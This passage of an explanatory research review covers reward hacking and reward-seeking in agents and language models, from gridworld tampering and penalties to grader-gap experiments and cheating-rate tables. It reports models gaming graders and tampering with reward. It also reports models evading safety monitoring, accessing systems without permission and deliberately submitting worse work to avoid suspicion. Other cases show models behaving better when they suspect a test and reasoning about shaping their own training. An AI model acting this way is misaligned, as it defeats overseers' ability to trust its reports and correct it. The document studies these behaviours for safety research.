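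The needs themselves helped. In one setting, 11 of 20 runs solved the task with the task reward alone, and all 20 solved it when Metoyer added the needs. When the agents could also reset those needs, 1 of 20 runs solved it.

### When the reward favours the task and the learner still fails

In Selfgrade, the models learned the behavior that was rewarded. A designer could have predicted this from the lemma, and a better learner would have reached the same result sooner. In DoorKey, the agents abandoned the task even though doing so earns less than half the reward of the best plans.

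The same grid produced another failure that did not involve the reset. When needs grew quickly, 9 of 10 agents kept dropping the key and picking it up again, which relieved one need while the other two stayed close to their maximum. Their average return was about −0.94, far worse than they would have got by solving the task.

Causal diagrams and similar analyses of incentives describe what a perfect optimiser would do. A designer who used them to analyse Metoyer's reward would correctly conclude that it gives an agent no reason to abandon the task, but the agent might still never learn the task. A bounded reward limits how much an agent can gain by tampering, but it isn't a safeguard by itself.

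Çağatan and Zhao (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that language models can also get stuck on a poor strategy. They made text versions of the environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which have a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designers want. In one, the agent waters tomatoes but can also use a bucket to make every tomato look watered. The two standard learning programs tested in 2017 earned high visible rewards there but poor hidden scores. GPT-5-mini, with no training on the grids, averaged 13.3 on the visible reward and 3.4 on the hidden score.

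These scores are hard to interpret because Çağatan and Zhao did not tell the models what the goal was. Even a good score could mislead. Qwen3-235B-Thinking appeared willing to let the environment shut it down, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models on four of the environments, but not the one with tomatoes, so these results concern reward hacking in general, not tampering. In Boat Race, an agent gets points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and the designers want it to complete laps. The trained models went back and forth over one tile, earning a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a failure to explore. But in the earlier test, the one model that completed laps earned a visible reward of only about 24, so exploring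 would have gained the trained models very little.

In another environment, taking a shortcut loses points only when a supervisor is present. The shortcut does earn more when nobody is watching, and further exploration would not change that. Çağatan and Zhao tried giving credit for individual steps, prompting the models to explore, and rewarding varied output, but none of these solved the problem.

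### Which safeguards worked

The table lists the safeguards from the two main experiments, starting with the one that has the strongest evidence.

| Safeguard | Without it | With it | Where tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the tampering action | 2 of 100 runs solved the task | 91 of 100 | Two grid tasks |
| Charging 0.1 per press | 1 of 20 runs solved the task | 20 of 20 | One setting of one grid task |
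| Separating the grade from the reward | Grades on summaries about 0.92 too high | About 0.55 too high | Two small language models |

As expected, the agents learn the tasks when the action is removed. This shows that they were able to learn them and that the reset had stopped them. Removing the action may be difficult outside a toy environment, because the reward function is part of the same world as the agent.

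Metoyer tested several penalties for pressing. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 3 of 20 runs solved the task, while all 20 did with a penalty of 0.1 or 1. A rough calculation suggests why the results changed between 0.01 and 0.1. When pressing carried no penalty, the agents pressed about once every 16 steps, so each press relieved a drive of about 0.03, which is more than 0.01 but less than 0.1. As with the lock on Ruth's switch, a penalty works only if it is greater than the value of pressing at the time. Metoyer had predicted before training that 0.1 would be too small, so that value was not chosen to make the safeguard look good. Learning was still slower than with no reset action.

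*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) provides weaker evidence for using penalties. A simulated cleaning robot could carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and its sensor rewarded both. When trained on the sensor's reward alone, the robot binned none of the four pieces of dirt. After Osei added a penalty for hiding dirt or failing to deliver it, the robot binned two. But Osei also gave the penalised robot examples of honest cleaning and trained it for longer, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement. The experiment used only one fixed layout.

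In both of these grids, the software detected exactly when the agent had cheated. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, trained a tampering detector and penalised whatever it flagged. The agent eventually learned to tamper in ways the detector missed, and the penalty did not make tampering less common. How well a penalty works therefore depends on how reliably tampering is detected.

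Separating the grade from the reward comes last because the evidence is approximate averages from two small models, and much of the inflation remained. It may still be the easiest of the three to apply to language models, since a developer can leave the model's grade out of the reward. Africa and Ting warn that a model that understood how people use its grades might inflate them anyway, for example to influence whether it gets deployed. Uesato and colleagues had more success with a stricter separation, in which the agent learns from feedback on an action chosen independently of the one it takes. The agent then gains nothing from tampering that raises the feedback on every action equally.

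None of these methods makes the agent itself reject wireheading. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tried to achieve this by building current-utility evaluation into ordinary learners. When an experience brings a surprising reward, their agent predicts how it would behave after training with and without that experience. It scores both futures using its current value estimates, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In a grid with rocks and diamonds, for example, a switch makes each rock give a reward of 10. An agent that has learned to prefer diamonds discards the experience of being rewarded for rocks, because learning from it would make the agent collect rocks.

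The method worked in four grids and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each. The agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while ordinary learners exploited the flaws. Pricing has been tested less widely. But the agent must begin with experience that contains no hacking, so that its present values are roughly right. In most of the tests, it also judged the two futures using the environment's true dynamics, which a real agent would have to estimate.

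Making agents safer can also make them less useful. Heath (2026) found in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that agents trained to look only a short way ahead and win an overseer's approval did not cheat. But when the overseer was learned and imperfect, they seldom did the task either.

### What toy settings leave unknown

In both main experiments, tampering takes a single action that is always available. A real system might have to find the code that computes its reward, gain access to it and change it, earning no reward in the meantime. That delay should keep a sufficiently impatient agent from tampering, but neither experiment varied it. Metoyer also used one set of training settings almost throughout. It included a small bonus for random behaviour, which could matter a great deal because the failed agents act almost at random.

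Neither experiment shows that an agent wants reward. A language model in Selfgrade only has to become more likely to write a high grade, which training can achieve even if the model has no concept of reward. The agents in DoorKey had barely learned to pursue anything. Both results are so far compatible with Turner's view that reward can shape an agent without becoming its main goal.

A more capable learner might do better in DoorKey, where the reward favours the task, because an agent that explored well should eventually solve it. It might do worse in Selfgrade, because it should find the inflated grade sooner. The text grids offer a little evidence on the effect of model size. In the environment with the absent supervisor, the largest model that Çağatan and Zhao trained, with 14 billion parameters, had a hidden score of about 25, while two of the three runs at 7 billion reached about 10.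 But at both sizes the visible reward was about 15 points higher than the hidden score.

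## Whether large language models pursue reward itself

The small models that learned to inflate their own grades did not need to know what a grade was. Larger models can describe how developers train them, guess what a grader will check, and write out their reasoning before they act. Turner did not rule out that training could make such a model pursue reward, and since July 2026 researchers have had a way to test for this.

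### Why good behaviour cannot settle the question

Suppose two models learn to write programs by reinforcement learning. An automated grader scores each program by running a set of tests on it. One model's goal is to write programs that work, and the other's is to get a high score from the grader. As long as the tests catch every fault, writing a working program is the best way to achieve either goal, so the models behave alike and get the same score. They behave differently only when a model finds a gap in the tests or when there is no grader.

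Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They compare this with a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, because in training the coin had always been at the right-hand end. Designers can expose that mistake by moving the coin. Reward-seeking is harder to expose because every training environment has a grader, and a model that correctly predicts what each grader rewards will score well in all of them, so training won't penalise it.

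A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it is pursuing reward. In one test, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training for a random odd number, while a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model wrote that it should please the grader, and answered 4. A model can also tailor its actions to a grader without writing about it. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

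Researchers could tell a model in the prompt what the grader rewards and watch what it does, but capable models may recognise this as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that, and it gave the same answer a loyal model would have given.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, developed a method for changing what a model believes without using the prompt. They train the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, that all treat some claim as true. The documents describe what graders and other people prefer but never how AI models behave, because a model might imitate the behaviour described.

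Teaching a model one fact is not enough. Suppose it learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and starts to use them in place of longer loops. It may be serving the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. The documents therefore set the grader against somebody else, such as OpenAI's leadership. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants comprehensions and the leadership wants loops, and another copy learns the reverse. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, defines the measure as

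grader gap = R(G wants f, D wants not-f) − R(G wants not-f, D wants f)

where f is a feature such as using comprehensions, G is the grader, D is the opposing party, and R is how often the model's answers show the feature. With invented numbers, three kinds of model would score as follows:

| Model | Uses comprehensions when the grader wants them and the leadership does not | Uses comprehensions when the leadership wants them and the grader does not | Grader gap |
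|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 90% | 10% | +80 points |
| Follows the leadership | 10% | 90% | −80 points |
| Just likes comprehensions | 70% | 70% | 0 |

For most of their results, Højmark and colleagues convert the rates to log-odds before subtracting them, because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move. A rise from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds, while a rise from 50% to 51% hardly changes them.

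To check that the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, noting that gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader before they changed it. That is plausible, but it makes the size of a single gap hard to interpret. A change in the gap from one version of a model to another is better evidence.

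One such comparison uses models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had separately trained to reward hack. The average gap on comprehensions was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the reward-hacking version. The gap rose only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had learned to reward hack less thoroughly. A model can also reward hack out of narrow habit, for instance by always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without considering a grader. The jump to 86 suggests that gpt-oss-120b had learned something more general than such a habit.

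### What happened over o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then studied four versions of o3, saved at successive points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three coding habits, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

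The gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on. When the documents set users against the leadership, or either of them against a fictional European law, the gap changed comparatively little. This helps rule out the possibility that later versions were just better at absorbing documents, which would have made them respond more strongly to every authority. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on short Python tasks but small or uncertain on some other sets of tasks.

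Using the wrong quotation marks harms nobody, so the researchers repeated the test with honesty. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing by any means while the leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
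|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it had seen any documents, so the 87% does not show that the documents corrupted an honest model. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, but it may have kept its word only because it expected to be rewarded. The same pattern appeared in a task where the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator. Both tasks resemble the situations in the documents, so the effect could be weaker in unfamiliar ones.

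These versions of o3 are not the model that OpenAI released, and safety training might have reduced the gap. But it might only have taught the model that graders reward honesty, in which case the model would behave well as long as it believed this.

### Wanting the grade for itself, or for something else

The grader gap does not distinguish a terminal reward-seeker, which treats the grader's approval as an end in itself, from an instrumental one, which seeks approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding retraining. Similarly, Ruth might want her carpentry teacher's approval because she enjoys it, or because she needs it to keep her apprenticeship. Either way, she would change how she cut a joint if she heard that the teacher preferred a different method.

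The difference matters for wireheading because a terminal reward-seeker would have a reason to take over the grader, as the reward maximisers in the formal models do. An instrumental one would stop seeking reward once nobody could retrain it, and would then pursue its original goal. Højmark and colleagues mention a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the answers to a task and submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score might look suspicious. A model whose only goal was the highest score would have no reason to do this unless it expected that somebody might check and take the score away. The Mythos model could equally have been avoiding suspicion for the sake of some other goal.

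### A model trained where cheating paid

Reward-seeking was a side effect in the o3 run, but Anthropic has trained models in conditions likely to encourage it. In a study published in November 2025, Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to reward hack, then trained it on some of the company's real coding environments. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom describe this result as emergent misalignment. Later training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, according to Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026).

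Rogero also describes the remedy that worked better, which is to tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. The model may still cheat, but it is then following instructions, and its cheating is less likely to spread into other misconduct. Researchers don't fully understand why, and the method has gaps. The result suggests that a reward's effect depends partly on how the model interprets its own behavior when it earns the reward, which fits the idea that reward reinforces the thoughts that came before it.

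In August 2026 Anthropic reported a larger experiment. It trained an Opus-sized model on 80 production environments it knew were open to cheating, to approximate what might have happened without its usual efforts to prevent cheating. The resulting model was willing to tamper with its own reward function. In simulations it also broke into computer systems without permission and tried to evade safety monitoring when this helped it cheat, which it never did before this training. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. When a test had no clear grader and misconduct offered no reward, the model behaved well.

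This experiment came closer than any other to producing a language model that wants reward. Unlike the small models that graded themselves, Anthropic's model looked for new ways to raise its score in situations it had not encountered in training. Its desire seems to have been limited, though, because Anthropic found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the current episode (a single attempt at a task that ends with a score).

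That limit affects how long an agent will go without reward to take control of its grader. Suppose an episode lasts ten steps, honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per step, and taking control of the grader requires k steps without reward, after which every step earns 1. An agent that cares only about this episode compares 6 with 10 − k, so it tampers only if taking control requires fewer than four steps. If it also cared about the next nine episodes and could keep control throughout, it would compare 60 with 100 − k and would accept up to 39 steps without reward. Ring and Orseau's idealised agent, which would defend its source of reward indefinitely, is an extreme case of the second kind. Anthropic's model resembles the first, but it still did serious things within a single episode.

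The researchers also found it very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural tests that anything was wrong with the model. This slightly weakens their reassuring result, because a model that sought reward over longer periods might have reason to hide it, and they would have had to look for such behaviour with similar tests.

### How often released models cheat

In December 2026, news outlets reported that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by Gray Swan, a company that also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The reward hacking score is the share of runs in which a model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results for several models that Gray Swan's front page leaves out.

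| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

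Small differences in the table mean little, since the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The large differences are real and do not depend only on how new a model is. Gemini 4 Hydrogen came out within a week of GPT-6.2 Astra and cheated over twenty times as often.

Gray Swan's definition of cheating is also broad, covering both tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to finish a job. In one scenario, an agent that had to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. An agent might do that only to finish the job, without pursuing a score.

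Cheating rates vary widely with the task. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity problems and found that 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating, such as looking up published solutions. Strict instructions that listed forbidden behaviour reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though a warning increased it in four of the models. The tests date from July, before the newest models, but task difficulty probably also explains part of the difference from Gray Swan's figures. Rogero cites a finding that models which do not cheat on standard tasks may start again on harder versions. He also reports mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more often.

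Some of the recent improvement seems to carry over to ordinary work. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks in a simulation, and GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

A low rate of cheating on a test can mislead if the model knows it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a quick and tentative experiment, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous model, Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%.

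Fable 5.2 behaved better once it knew what somebody was measuring, which looks like reward-seeking but could also be a wish to please the people running the task. The model may have inferred from the extra line that they cared about how it behaved, and wanting to please them would also have made it cheat less. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it changed only one belief and did not make the grader's criteria conflict with what anyone else wanted. Separating them would take something like the experiment with the two copies of o3.

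The same problem affects any comparison of cheating rates. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% could come from a model that does not care about scores, or from one that cares about them a great deal and has learned that cheating loses points. The low rate is good news in either case for someone choosing a model, at least on tasks where the model expects someone to check.

### Models that reason about what training will do to them

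Anthropic's reward-seeker showed no sign of caring about reward after its current score. Another model has shown some concern for what happens after it is scored, though not for reward. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts from routine tests of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In them, the model occasionally reasons that developers might train future models on its answers, so a bad action now would make similar actions more likely later. Sometimes it also asks what kind of agent it wants to be, and takes this into account when deciding what to do. Nobody had prompted it to reason this way, and the tasks did not mention training.

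Højmark and Newman call this "update-aware reasoning". Their best guess is that it grew out of reward-seeking and the habit of thinking about oversight during reinforcement learning. Reasoning about what the grader wants is close to reasoning about how the grade will change the model.

On the surface, this closely resembles a second-order desire. Ruth wishes she did not crave cigarettes, and avoids the tobacconist's partly so that the craving will fade. GLM-5.3 likewise avoids an action partly so that training will not give it, or its successors, a tendency to repeat it. Byrnes predicted that an agent that understood how rewards change its desires could develop desires about those changes, and Turner's imaginary robot avoids its reward button for a similar reason.

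The same words have less flattering explanations. GLM-5.3 might be protecting its goals only because a changed model would achieve less of what the current one wants, just as the chess agent keeps its goal in order to win more games. That would not be a meta-want in Frankfurt's sense. Or GLM-5.3 might have learned that graders favour answers that show concern for its future conduct, in which case its apparent meta-want would be another way of seeking reward.

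Højmark and colleagues say their method could measure dispositions other than reward-seeking, and it seems well suited to measuring concern about future models. Researchers could teach one copy of GLM-5.3 that graders reward this concern and that its developers dislike it, and teach another copy the reverse. If the concern appeared only in the copy whose grader rewarded it, there would be little reason to call it a meta-want.

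The comparison with Ruth can also mislead because her meta-wants are about whether she herself will live with the craving. Much of GLM-5.3's reasoning is about future models, which may be later versions of itself or different systems that developers train on its answers. It is therefore partly like a parent who behaves well in front of the children. A parent can strongly want a child to grow up honest without having any particular want about the parent's own desires.

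Whatever its cause, this reasoning could make a model harder to correct. The model could behave as its trainers wish during training so that they don't change its goals, then pursue those goals afterwards. In the examples Højmark and Newman found, GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended. If it were wrong, the same reasoning would lead it to protect goals they didn't intend.

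The developers also could not settle the matter by asking the model whether it endorses its goals. If training rewards a model for saying that it wants to stay honest, it will say so whether or not it is honest, and its statement will be no better evidence than Ruth's approval of the current. The developers would learn more from what the model does when it believes that honesty will reduce its reward and that nobody will find out if it lies.
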